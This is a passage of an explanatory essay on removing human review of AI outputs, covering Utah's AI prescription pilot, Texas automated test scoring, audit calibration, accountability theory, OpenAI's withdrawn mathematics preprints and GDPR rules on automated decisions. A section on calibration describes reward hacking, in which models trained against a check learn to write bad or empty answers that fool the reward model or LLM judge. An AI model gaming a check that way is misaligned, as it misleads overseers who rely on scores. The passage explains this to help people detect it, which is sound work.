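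That is a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it doesn't address the board's objection to the later stages, in which no physician will review most refills before patients receive them. The officials defend those stages by arguing that each depends on safe results in the one before, and that the AI has to go through the same questions as a physician, including side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. So the two sides disagree partly about whether an AI's questions can count as an assessment, and agreement rates alone cannot settle that.

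In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) quotes Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, who doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. In July physicians were still reviewing all of Doctronic's refill orders, although the company expected to move to automated refills soon. People also disagree about whether federal regulators should approve such systems as medical devices.

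### Who pays if a prescription does harm

Under the Doctronic agreement, patients keep all their legal remedies, and anyone harmed by the AI can still sue the company. The company also agrees to cover claims and losses that the state's AI office and its Division of Professional Licensing incur because of the pilot.

Under the exemption, the state licensing division won't take action over the AI authorising renewals as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. Similarly, it won't act against physicians named as prescribers on the renewals if that was their only involvement and they had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A named physician could still be sued over a renewal, but the division wouldn't discipline them just for being named on it.

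The state's public description sounds stricter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that the clinicians named in each agreement are accountable for the tool and that the pilots don't change their licensing standards. The standards themselves may be unchanged, but the division has promised not to enforce some of them in these cases. The office also requires companies to insure against malpractice claims involving AI or set aside their own funds, and forbids broad disclaimers of liability for medical harm in their terms of use.

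Under these terms, the patient has somebody to sue at every stage of the pilot. The terms do not change with the amount of review, so a patient has the same remedies whether a physician approved the renewal or no physician read it.

### How Texas scores its school tests

Texas uses automated scoring for the written answers in STAAR, its state school tests. It trains each scoring engine on about 3,000 responses that people have scored twice. The engine then scores every English response, and people also score at least 25% of them. Scoring pauses if the two sets of scores diverge. People score all the Spanish responses. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), a person's score always overrides the engine's.

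The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* studies this hybrid system on 9.7 million reading and writing responses from a single season. People scored 28% of them, for three different reasons:

| Why a response went to a person | Responses | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Engine had low confidence in its score | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Unusual vocabulary, language or scores | 222,471 | 2.3% |
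| Total | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

Only the first row is an audit sample. The engine agreed less with people on the low-confidence responses, as its designers intended, so including those responses would make the engine look worse than it is. The human scorers could not see the engine's scores and so could not be swayed by them.

Texas also used the random sample for fresh labels. Cambium Assessment, the engine's maker, had trained the first engines on field tests from 2022 and 2023. During the 2024 tests, it retrained them on that season's responses and used them to score everything again. Retraining was sensible because students may write differently from one year to the next, and human scorers may apply the standard differently.

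Every question met Cambium's criteria on the full random sample. However, the company has an interest in the result, and its criteria are looser than the state's description of them. The agency's 2023 document requires the engine to agree with people as often as people agree with each other, while Cambium's criterion for short answers allows exact agreement to be up to 5.25 percentage points lower. The full random sample also included responses on which the engines had just been retrained, which tends to inflate their results. Cambium's separate test on responses held back from training is fairer.

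The random sample also left out some essays that software scored zero. The software automatically gives a zero to any essay that has fewer than nine words or that matches the passage, the question or the instructions in at least 80% of its text, and people don't review these essays. In the third grade, automatic zeros of all kinds made up about 16% of essays. Most were probably right, because it's hard to write a good essay in so few words. But some children may have quoted heavily and still added something of their own, and the audit could not have found those essays.

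### What the Dallas rescores show

Parents and school districts in Texas can pay to have a person score a response again, and the state waives the fee if the score changes. When the Dallas school district requested rescores, about a third of the scores went up. This doesn't show that the engine marks a third of all students too low, because the district only had some responses rescored and they may not be typical.

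But the district chose which responses to send. Suppose the engine scores 1,000 responses, 100 of them a point too low, 100 a point too high and 800 correctly, so its average is exactly right. Teachers look for suspiciously low scores and pick out 240 responses, including 80 of the 100 scored too low. A third of the requested scores will then go up, although only a tenth of all scores were too low. Nobody requests a check of the 100 scores that were too high. The fee strengthens this effect by discouraging requests that are unlikely to succeed, and rescoring also cannot lower a score of zero.

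Some of the scores would have risen even if a person had given the first score. Scorers differ, and a response that got an unusually low score from one person will tend to get a higher score from the next. To find out whether the engine gave lower scores than people, the state would have to rescore a random sample of responses scored by the engine and another of responses scored by people, and compare how many scores rose and fell in each. The random check comes close to this, and Cambium used it to test whether the engine's average scores differed from people's by more than a set amount.

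A ruling on the rescores similarly concluded that rescoring shows disagreement but not which score was right. A second human score would be better evidence if the second scorer had more expertise or time than the first. A separate rescoring of Texas tests in 2026 did not involve the engine, so it is not evidence of how accurate automated scoring is.

The rescores can't replace an audit, but they are still useful to the students concerned. They also work as a form of escalation, in which the people who know the student's work decide what deserves a second look.

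### Why a calibration expires

Error rates measured last year may not hold today, partly because the check receives new kinds of input. If the shop starts selling hearing aids, which have their own return rules, the check may apply the rules for headphones with high confidence. Some of these changes can be detected without labels. Texas, for instance, sends a response to people if it contains too many words that were missing from the engine's training data. The shop could watch for new product names, or for a sudden change in the share of answers that the check accepts. A change in that share doesn't reveal the cause, though, since the assistant may have improved.

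The check itself can also change, for example when a supplier updates the language model behind it, or an engineer rewords its instructions or moves its threshold. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune its system to approve more renewals, since physicians found many of its escalations too cautious. That change may well be right, but the extra approvals would come from borderline cases that the AI used to leave to physicians. The 91% agreement rate was measured on the old system's approvals, so it would be little guide to how often physicians would agree with the new ones.

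An organisation can easily test a change to an automated check by running the new version on old labelled items. If the new version gets more of them wrong than the previous one did, something is wrong. Because the old items stay the same, this test cannot detect a change in the inputs, so the organisation also needs to audit new items.

Calibration can fail fastest when developers train a model to satisfy the check. The shop's check accepts 30% of bad answers. If the assistant is rewarded for every accepted answer, training may teach it to write the kinds of bad answers that get through. In the extreme case, every answer would be bad and the check would accept them all. With the old error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction would then put the assistant's accuracy at (1 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6 = 117%. This impossible result would at least show that the old rates no longer applied, but less extreme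 cases would give no such warning.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this systematically at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring the effect with people would have required a huge number of labels, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices. They then selected answers, or trained a model to produce answers, that scored as highly as possible on a proxy. The proxy's scores kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose at first, peaked and then fell.

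When they generated many answers and kept the one that the proxy scored highest, the improvement in the gold score followed a simple formula:

gold improvement = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The improvement peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at a distance of 2 and returns to its starting value at 4. Larger proxies with more training labels generally allowed more improvement before the decline. The models are long obsolete, and the gold model only stood in for human judgement, but the experiment shows why a rising score is poor evidence of progress once a model has trained on it.

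LLM judges have the same problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes a training run in which a language model earned a reward whenever a judge decided that its answer matched the correct one. The model stopped solving the problems and learned to write just a short opening, such as a promise to work through the question step by step, which the judge often marked as correct. Some judges also accepted a single colon as an answer.

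The researchers made a judge much harder to fool by training it on 20,000 examples of such empty openings, labelled as wrong. This deals with the trick they had found, but a model under training may discover others. Developers should therefore have people review a random sample of high-scoring outputs throughout training. A sample taken before training would have contained few or none of these empty answers.

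### What should bring reviewers back

Under Utah's rules for its pilots, a company that has a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure must report it within 24 hours, stop the AI from acting alone and have physicians review every case again. Texas also monitors the engine's agreement with people every day during the tests, which lets it respond to gradual problems too.

An organisation can set such conditions in advance, while nobody is yet under pressure to explain away a bad result:

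- **Audits find too many errors.** If the highest plausible error rate, after allowing for what reviewers miss, rises above the break-even point in the decision rule, people should review every item of that kind.
- **The check changes.** After a new model, prompt or threshold, the old audits no longer count towards the error limit.
- **The inputs change.** A new product, drug or group of users should start under full review, as each of Doctronic's medicine groups now does.
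- **A model has trained against the check.** People should review its outputs before anyone relies on the check's scores for it.
- **A grave error gets through.** One serious harm may justify full review even if the average error rate looks acceptable, because it may be the first case of a new kind.

A return to full human review can be limited to the topics where the check makes mistakes. If the shop's audit shows that the check misjudges answers about hearing aids, employees can review all of those answers and leave delivery questions to the check. They should also review the hearing-aid answers the check has accepted since the last clean audit, because some customers will have acted on them.

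The shop can end full review again once it has enough new evidence. If it can tolerate errors in 2% of hearing-aid answers and its employees catch 60% of errors, it needs about 3 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6) = 250 reviewed answers in a row with no error found. It also has to keep enough reviewers trained in the return rules to handle a sudden increase in work.

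## Who is accountable for accepting a result

Once the shop reviews only a sample of its assistant's answers, most of them reach customers without an employee's approval. "Responsible" has several meanings, and only some of them depend on having a reviewer. Someone can therefore still be responsible for an unreviewed answer that costs a customer money, even if it may look as if nobody accepted it.

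### Cause, blame, accountability, liability and authority

Suppose a clinic lets an automated check approve repeat prescriptions. The check approves a blood thinner for a patient who has just started another drug that makes it dangerous, and the patient ends up in hospital.

| Question | Answer in this example |
|---|---|
| Who caused the harm? | An engineer at the supplier, who loaded a drug list that lacked this combination. The list came from a standard reference work, and the engineer had no reason to doubt it. |
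| Who is morally responsible? | The supplier's product manager, who had seen the check fail on similar patients and postponed the fix. |
| Who is accountable? | The clinic's medical director, who has to explain the approval to the medical board. |
| Who is liable? | The company that owns the clinic, which has to compensate the patient. |
| Who had authority to accept the result? | The clinic's head of prescribing, who decides which renewals the check may approve by itself. |

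In a small practice, one doctor might fill most of these roles, but here they are split among five parties. The engineer who caused the harm did nothing wrong.

This section uses the definition in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the example, the medical director is the actor and the medical board is the forum. A court, an employer or a parliament can also be a forum. If the director only posted an explanation online, and nobody could question it or act on it, the director would not be accountable.

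Accountability does not imply blame. The director may be able to show that the clinic tested the check carefully, and the board may then decide to do nothing. The product manager, by contrast, deserves blame but won't have to answer to anyone if nobody discovers that the fix was postponed.

### The argument that removing reviewers leaves a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper of that name. People normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because they can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that this reasoning fails for machines that learn, since even their makers cannot predict how they will behave. In his view, society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

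Matthias was writing about makers and operators, but a similar argument applies to reviewers:

1. Someone answers for accepting a result only if they could understand it and refuse it.
2. A reviewer can do both.
3. Without reviewers, nobody can do both for a single result.
4. So without reviewers, nobody answers for accepting it.

The conclusion follows from the first and third steps alone. The second step is meant to show that removing reviewers creates the gap. If reviewers often cannot understand or refuse a result either, the gap existed before they were removed.

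The first step draws on a view of blame common among philosophers, that people are morally responsible for a bad outcome only if they helped cause it and understood enough about what they were doing. But being accountable requires less. The medical director had never heard of this patient and still has to explain the approval to the board. So even if every step is true of blame, the argument does not show that nobody is accountable.

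### Reviewers who take the blame without having control

A reviewer may fail to meet the two conditions because the prompt omits information they need, a quota allows five seconds for each case, or the employer treats every refusal as a nuisance.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a human operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

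One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it only showed that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators therefore misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Many early accounts blamed the operators. They did make mistakes, but they were relying on misleading instruments that they had not designed. A reviewer who sees only an AI system's summary is in a similar position.

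Other reviewers deserve more of the blame than Elish's operators. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, considers academics who review a paper by submitting AI-written objections that they cannot evaluate or defend. Ye calls this "unowned judgment" because the reviewer is formally responsible for an opinion that nobody can defend. These reviewers could have read the paper and formed their own view, an alternative that Elish's operators did not have. Submitting an AI-written objection would be acceptable on Ye's account if the reviewer had checked it and could defend it.

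Reviewers can be accountable for accepting a result only when they have the information, time and power they need. The radiologists in the Swedish screening study had these because they examined the images themselves. Reviewers who lack them give only what Hill calls nominal approval, which can do harm if investigators stop at the reviewer's signature and never reach the people who could fix the check.

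### An experiment on feeling responsible

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of available choices affects people's sense of responsibility. They recruited 280 people online to watch ten short videos of delivery drones, and analysed the data from 274 of them. In each video, the drone got into trouble, for example in bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system made some actions unavailable because they were unsafe, so participants could choose from six, four, two or one, depending on their group.

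On the first nine flights, the AI never removed the correct action. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one. They then rated their own responsibility on a seven-point scale.

Participants with one permitted action felt less responsible than those in every other group. They also felt they knew less and had done less to cause the crash. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. With only about 70 people per group, the study could have missed a small difference, but removing four of the six options clearly had much less effect than removing five.

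People with only one permitted action could still refuse it, but across the study participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest this was because doing nothing could not save the drone. Being able to refuse therefore seems to matter only when refusing would achieve something. A programmer who refuses a dangerous command prevents harm, so permission prompts are better in this respect than the one-option drone task.

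These ratings measure how responsible people feel, and people can feel more or less responsible than they are. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, but people who had been given a choice still tended to feel responsible. Their answers may also reflect earlier flights. A manager who carelessly sets a check's threshold and never meets the people it harms may be largely to blame yet feel no responsibility.

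A company could easily design a review process that makes reviewers feel responsible without giving them a real choice. If it let them choose only between the AI's preferred action and one obviously bad alternative, they might feel that the decision was theirs, although the AI had in effect made it. Faas and colleagues call such options pseudo-choices and argue that they should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight.

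The experiment provides no evidence that feeling responsible makes people decide better. The group with one permitted action felt least responsible and made the best decisions, which is unsurprising because the AI had already picked the right action. With two or more actions, accuracy did not improve as the AI removed more of the bad ones. The researchers therefore ask whether a person should be required when the only design that improves safety leaves that person nothing to decide. The participants were novices in a simulation where no real drone could crash, so trained operators might react differently. The paper is also inconsistent about whether ratings of the AI's responsibility changed. They did not according to the abstract, but the results include a significant difference between one and six options.

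### Accepting results as a class

Someone can be accountable for accepting a result that nobody could have refused individually, because people often accept results in batches. A factory inspector who tests 50 light bulbs from a batch of 10,000 accepts the whole batch, including the bulbs that nobody tested. If too many fail, the inspector has to explain why the test was good enough.

The clinic's head of prescribing is in the same position. Suppose audits suggest that the check wrongly approves at most one renewal in 1,000, and the clinic handles 20,000 renewals a year. By letting the check approve them without review, the head of prescribing accepts that up to about 20 a year may be wrongly approved. Nobody knows in advance which ones, but the head of prescribing can understand the error rate and can refuse to use the check, so both conditions in the gap argument are met for the whole class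 of renewals.

Hill also points out that a policy can authorise actions in advance, so that no person needs to authorise each one when it happens. A confidence threshold is part of such a policy, because it determines which cases a person decides. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 takes decisions away from the physicians without changing their job descriptions, though the engineer who lowers it may think of it as a technical adjustment.

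Answering for a class of cases involves different questions from answering for one case. The medical board would ask the head of prescribing why the clinic chose this check and this threshold, how many errors it expected, what the audits found, and what it did when errors rose. A clinic that never audited could not answer most of these questions, but it would still be accountable, since the board could ask why it had relied on a check with an unknown error rate.

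This reply works best for errors of a known kind. Suppose the check handles a newly marketed drug badly. The head of prescribing did not knowingly accept those errors, so blame depends on whether the clinic should have kept new drugs under full review. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the problem, Matthias may be right that nobody deserves blame. The clinic can still explain what happened, correct the check and compensate the patient.

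### When many people share the choice

One person rarely chooses the check, its threshold and its audit. At the clinic, the supplier trained the check, an engineer set the threshold, the head of prescribing picked the drugs, and a finance manager cut the monthly audit from 200 cases to 50. After an accident, each can truthfully say that it would not have happened without the others' decisions. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

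Bovens lists four ways for a forum to assign accountability. It can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the people at the top on behalf of everyone below them, every member equally, or each person for their own contribution. Holding every member equally to account would be unfair to someone like a clinic's receptionist. Judging individual contributions is the fairest method, but the forum must reconstruct who decided what.

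Organisations can make that easier by assigning the decisions beforehand. Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints", where an institution lists the decisions for which a named person must be able to explain the reasoning, respond to challenges and correct mistakes. Ye intends these for peer review and journalism and reports no trial, but the idea suits automated checks well. A clinic could name who chooses the threshold, sets the size of the audit and decides when to bring reviewers back.

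The named person also needs power over those decisions. If the head of prescribing is accountable for missed errors but the finance manager controls the audit budget, the clinic has only moved the moral crumple zone from the reviewer to the head of prescribing.

### What the person harmed is owed

A patient might accept all of this and still be dissatisfied. Suppose the check refuses to renew a patient's medicine, and the clinic explains that the check's refusals are right 99% of the time. That is a reason to use the check, but the patient still doesn't know why this request was refused or whether this was one of the wrong refusals.

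Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notices a similar omission in research on human oversight, which usually examines whether the professional using an AI system exercises sound judgement. Ji argues that it matters more whether the people affected by consequential decisions can understand, question and reshape them. A reviewer who quietly approves everything gives an affected patient no way to do any of these things.

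The clinic could meet much of this demand by having a physician review a refusal when the patient asks. The physician would read the record, uphold or reverse the refusal, and give reasons. This takes far less work than reviewing every renewal, because most patients will not ask.

But review on request helps only people who suspect a mistake. Unlike the patient who was refused, the patient who received the dangerous blood thinner had no reason to complain until the harm was done. Reviewing results in advance is easier to justify when an error would cause serious harm before anyone could notice it, provided the reviewers catch enough of those errors.

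The physician's reasons would also explain whether the refusal was right, but not how the check arrived at it. This drawback is limited because patients mainly need to know whether they can have the medicine, and a person's stated reasons are not always the real ones either. In the causal inference experiment described earlier, practitioners repeated an AI agent's arguments as their own and seldom mentioned the agent.

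### The view that the organisation was accountable all along

A bank is accountable when its cash machine pays out too little, even though no employee counted the notes. If the customer complains, it would be odd for the bank to reply that nobody had accepted the transaction.

On this view, the company, not the reviewer, has always answered to the public. When an employee at the shop approved a reply about headphones, the employee answered to the shop, and the shop answered to the customer. Without the reviewer, no employee answers to the shop for the reply, but the shop still answers to the customer. The Utah prescribing pilots work in much the same way, since a patient can sue the company whether or not a physician read the renewal.

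This seems right about who has to answer, but it is less helpful about whether the organisation will be able to. An organisation can pay compensation, but only people can investigate and explain what happened. If nobody at the clinic knows which version of the check was running or what the last audit found, the clinic can apologise and pay but cannot give the explanation that Bovens's definition requires. Reviewers who kept notes on each case used to supply some of that information, so a clinic that stops using them should record the check's version, threshold and inputs for each decision.

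The organisation can be accountable for results even when somebody accepts them as a class rather than one by one. The clinic answers to outsiders. Inside the clinic, the people who chose the check and its limits answer to management and prepare the clinic's explanation. With both in place, there can still be somebody to hold to account after reviewers are removed, though the clinic may lose the person who knew most about a particular case.

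### Two clinics and a check that never errs

Two thought experiments help separate review from accountability. In the first, two clinics use the same check on identical sets of 20,000 renewals, and both wrongly approve the same 20. At the second clinic, a physician also signs every approval without thinking about any of them.

According to the gap argument, someone answers for the approvals at the second clinic if the physician could have understood and refused them. Whether the physician could have done so depends on why they approve cases without thinking. If the clinic allows five seconds per case, the physician could not have understood the cases, and the clinic has to answer for the schedule. If the physician has ten minutes per case and spends them on the phone, the physician should answer for negligence. In that case, the second clinic has one more person at fault, but its patients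 are no safer and nobody is better able to explain the 20 approvals.

Some people take more care when their name is on a decision, as a defender of signatures could object. The thought experiment assumes a reviewer who does not, so it is an argument against treating a signature as accountability in itself, but not against careful review.

In the second thought experiment, the shop's check never errs, so it accepts an answer if and only if the answer follows the returns policy. An employee who reviewed its decisions could add only delays and mistakes. If accountability required a person to be able to refuse each result, the shop would have to pay someone to fill that role, even though refusing any answer the check had accepted would be wrong.

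Even with a perfect check, the shop would be accountable for its return policy. A customer who missed the deadline by a day after a month in hospital might agree that the check had applied the policy correctly, but complain that the policy was unfair. People chose the deadline and decided that the check should apply it without exceptions. They would no longer need to look for the check's errors, but they would still have to decide what it should check and whether to rely on it.

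### OpenAI's withdrawn papers

No audit can prove that a check never errs. Lean's kernel is more reliable than most checks, and far more reliable than an LLM judge, though according to Xena it has had at least one soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof. Mathematics is therefore a good place to look for accountability problems that better checking cannot solve.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes a strict rule that mathematicians have traditionally followed, which is that everyone named as an author on a paper should understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. AGMAI is an independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and it based its recommendations on more than 600 replies from the profession. The group notes that AI can now produce arguments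 that the person who asked for them cannot understand, verify or take responsibility for, which is the gap argument applied to mathematics.

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

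None of the three came with Lean code, according to Xena, so no proof checker had accepted them. If someone had tried to formalise the faulty argument, the kernel should have rejected it, because it checks every step. That is a better reason to trust the kernel than the withdrawals, which are weak statistical evidence that papers with Lean code are safer. The withdrawals stem from one error, and only around 45% of the manuscripts had any Lean code, so a single error would probably have occurred in work without it even if formalisation made no difference.

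OpenAI answered for the three papers as a company. It published an explanation of the flaw in each and revised 14 other papers, for example by repairing proofs and correcting statements, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. A spokesperson said the company welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians, tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot fix.

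OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the release, names only "OpenAI" as its author. It mentions a procedure for revising papers but does not say who is responsible for their correctness. OpenAI did take responsibility for the correctness of an earlier set of ten results, in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It also said there that its AI system had generated the arguments and that claiming human authorship for such a proof would be misleading.

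So the case had an actor that explained itself and a forum, the mathematical community, that could question it and pass judgement. The possible consequences were mostly informal. 金融界 reports that an independent association of professional mathematicians urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, and that Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, shared its statement. But the association objected to the release of hundreds of papers at once, which it called a display of power, and not to the sign error in particular.

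AGMAI had advised OpenAI on how to release its results, but its role was only advisory. According to the group's website, AGMAI has no power to decide anything at an AI company, and each company is responsible for its own decisions.

### Accepting a theorem without understanding its proof

When a paper does come with Lean code, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, because the kernel checks only the proof. Four days after the October release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results had complete Lean certificates but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A mid-November post on Xena still described the necessary tests as incomplete for many of the papers. Its author had no reason to expect them to fail and noted that anyone could run them.

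The amount of reading needed to vouch for a formal statement varies enormously. The release includes a major theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. According to Leech and colleagues, the theorem's formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard mathematics library, so a mathematician who knows Lean could reasonably vouch for it after a short reading. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond that library. A person who vouched for that statement without checking the definitions in that code would be like the physician at the second clinic.

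Relying on one paper can also mean accepting others. The release contains a 62-page solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether an algorithm can tell if an equation has solutions among the fractions. The solution depends on two other new results from the same release. Someone who builds on it is relying on all three papers, much as the two manuscripts relied on the one with the sign error.

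Xena also gives an example of someone refusing to vouch for a result too early. Anthropic had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked the post's author to look at its 13 million lines of code. He ran out of memory trying to compile it, and told Anthropic he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

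Nobody could read 13 million lines, but the author could still answer for the claim that the code compiles, because he knew what the test showed, ran it himself and had been free to say no. "Understand it" in the gap argument is therefore ambiguous. To answer for accepting a theorem as true, a person needs to understand the statement and what the checker guarantees, but does not need to follow the proof.

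Mathematicians disagree about whether that is enough. Hales (2026) holds in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that what matters about mathematics is its consistency and its unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilisation. A checked proof of a correctly stated theorem provides both. AGMAI considers human understanding paramount, and a proof that nobody has understood does not provide it, however certain the result.

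Some specialists in formal proof also want people to stay involved. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but oppose calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They think doing this badly would probably cause lasting damage. As the examples above show, one risk is that a theorem built on thousands of unchecked definitions is only as trustworthy as those definitions.

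The dispute is partly about what an author should have to answer for. A company can answer for a theorem's truth with a proof checker and someone to read the statement. But mathematicians customarily also explain their arguments at seminars and take questions from colleagues, and if authors must do this too, someone has to learn the proof. OpenAI has said it will fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI, so the people who explain some of these proofs may have had no part in publishing them.

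## Legal and professional duties when no person checks each result

A clinic may be able to take responsibility for prescriptions that no physician read, but the law does not always allow this. Some rules require a person to take part in each decision, while others let a named person take responsibility for a large body of work without reading all of it. In a few cases, the maker of an automated system agrees to pay for its mistakes.

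### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, and can also give their side and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on health data and other sensitive information.

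An answer about returning headphones would rarely affect anyone that much. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that does.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had to decide who makes such a decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions.

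The court disagreed, holding that producing the score was itself an automated decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so people are protected without having to invoke it.

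Suppose a letting agency buys risk scores for prospective tenants, and its staff turn down 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score. Under the court's reasoning, the score is probably the decision, even though an employee clicked "refuse" each time. If the staff instead phone previous landlords and accept 40 of the 100, the score is more likely to be one factor among several, though the court did not set a cut-off.

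This test depends on how much the score influences the result, not on how accurate the score is. If staff followed the score because it was nearly always right, the score would still count as the decision.

### What regulators accept as human involvement

A signature alone does not take a decision outside Article 22. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, says that reviewers should be able to consider facts the algorithm does not have. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. The document also warns that employers can undermine a review, for instance by telling insurance claims assessors not to side with policyholders too often. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch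 Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

In August 2026 the same authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or customers rated the drivers too low. Persistently low ratings could lead to a permanent ban. The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). The case covers 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers.

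The regulators and Uber disagree about whether people were involved in the decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* quotes Uber's reply that its policies include human reviews. A review policy is weak evidence that anyone reviewed these decisions, and the company's records should show whether someone did. Uber also says that few drivers were affected. ioplus' *Uber fined €825M* reports the company's figure of 126 drivers deactivated in Europe in 2021 over low ratings, but that figure leaves out the fraud suspensions and other years. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board of European privacy regulators, reports that Uber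 has stopped the practices and appealed, and that there is no final ruling yet.

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human role in several of Uber's dismissals had been little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what its reviewers were qualified to judge.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. A draft compromise between member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

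### How the UK changed the rule

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. They took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under the UK's amended version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide a person to intervene on request.

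The new text also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, meaningful involvement requires a trained person with the authority to change the decision to consider the relevant information before each decision takes effect. Designing the system does not count, and neither does ad hoc spot-checking, because it leaves some decisions unchecked.

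Suppose a lender applies the sampling methods described earlier to 10,000 loan applications decided by its system. Before the applicants hear the outcome, employees properly review the 500 decisions on which the system is least confident and a random 200 of the rest. The other 9,300 decisions are solely automated, however good the audit results are. In the UK, the lender can still make those decisions this way if it provides the safeguards. In the EU, it also needs a contract that makes automation necessary, a law that authorises it, or the applicants' explicit consent.

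The change helps the lender more than the clinic, because UK law still restricts automated decisions based on health data. Such decisions generally require either explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority.

What reviewers must do is still somewhat uncertain. Ministers can make regulations that define meaningful involvement for particular cases, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still listed the final guidance as forthcoming. An ICO impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. The regulator has been clearer about who is responsible. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports its October warning that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously.

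### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

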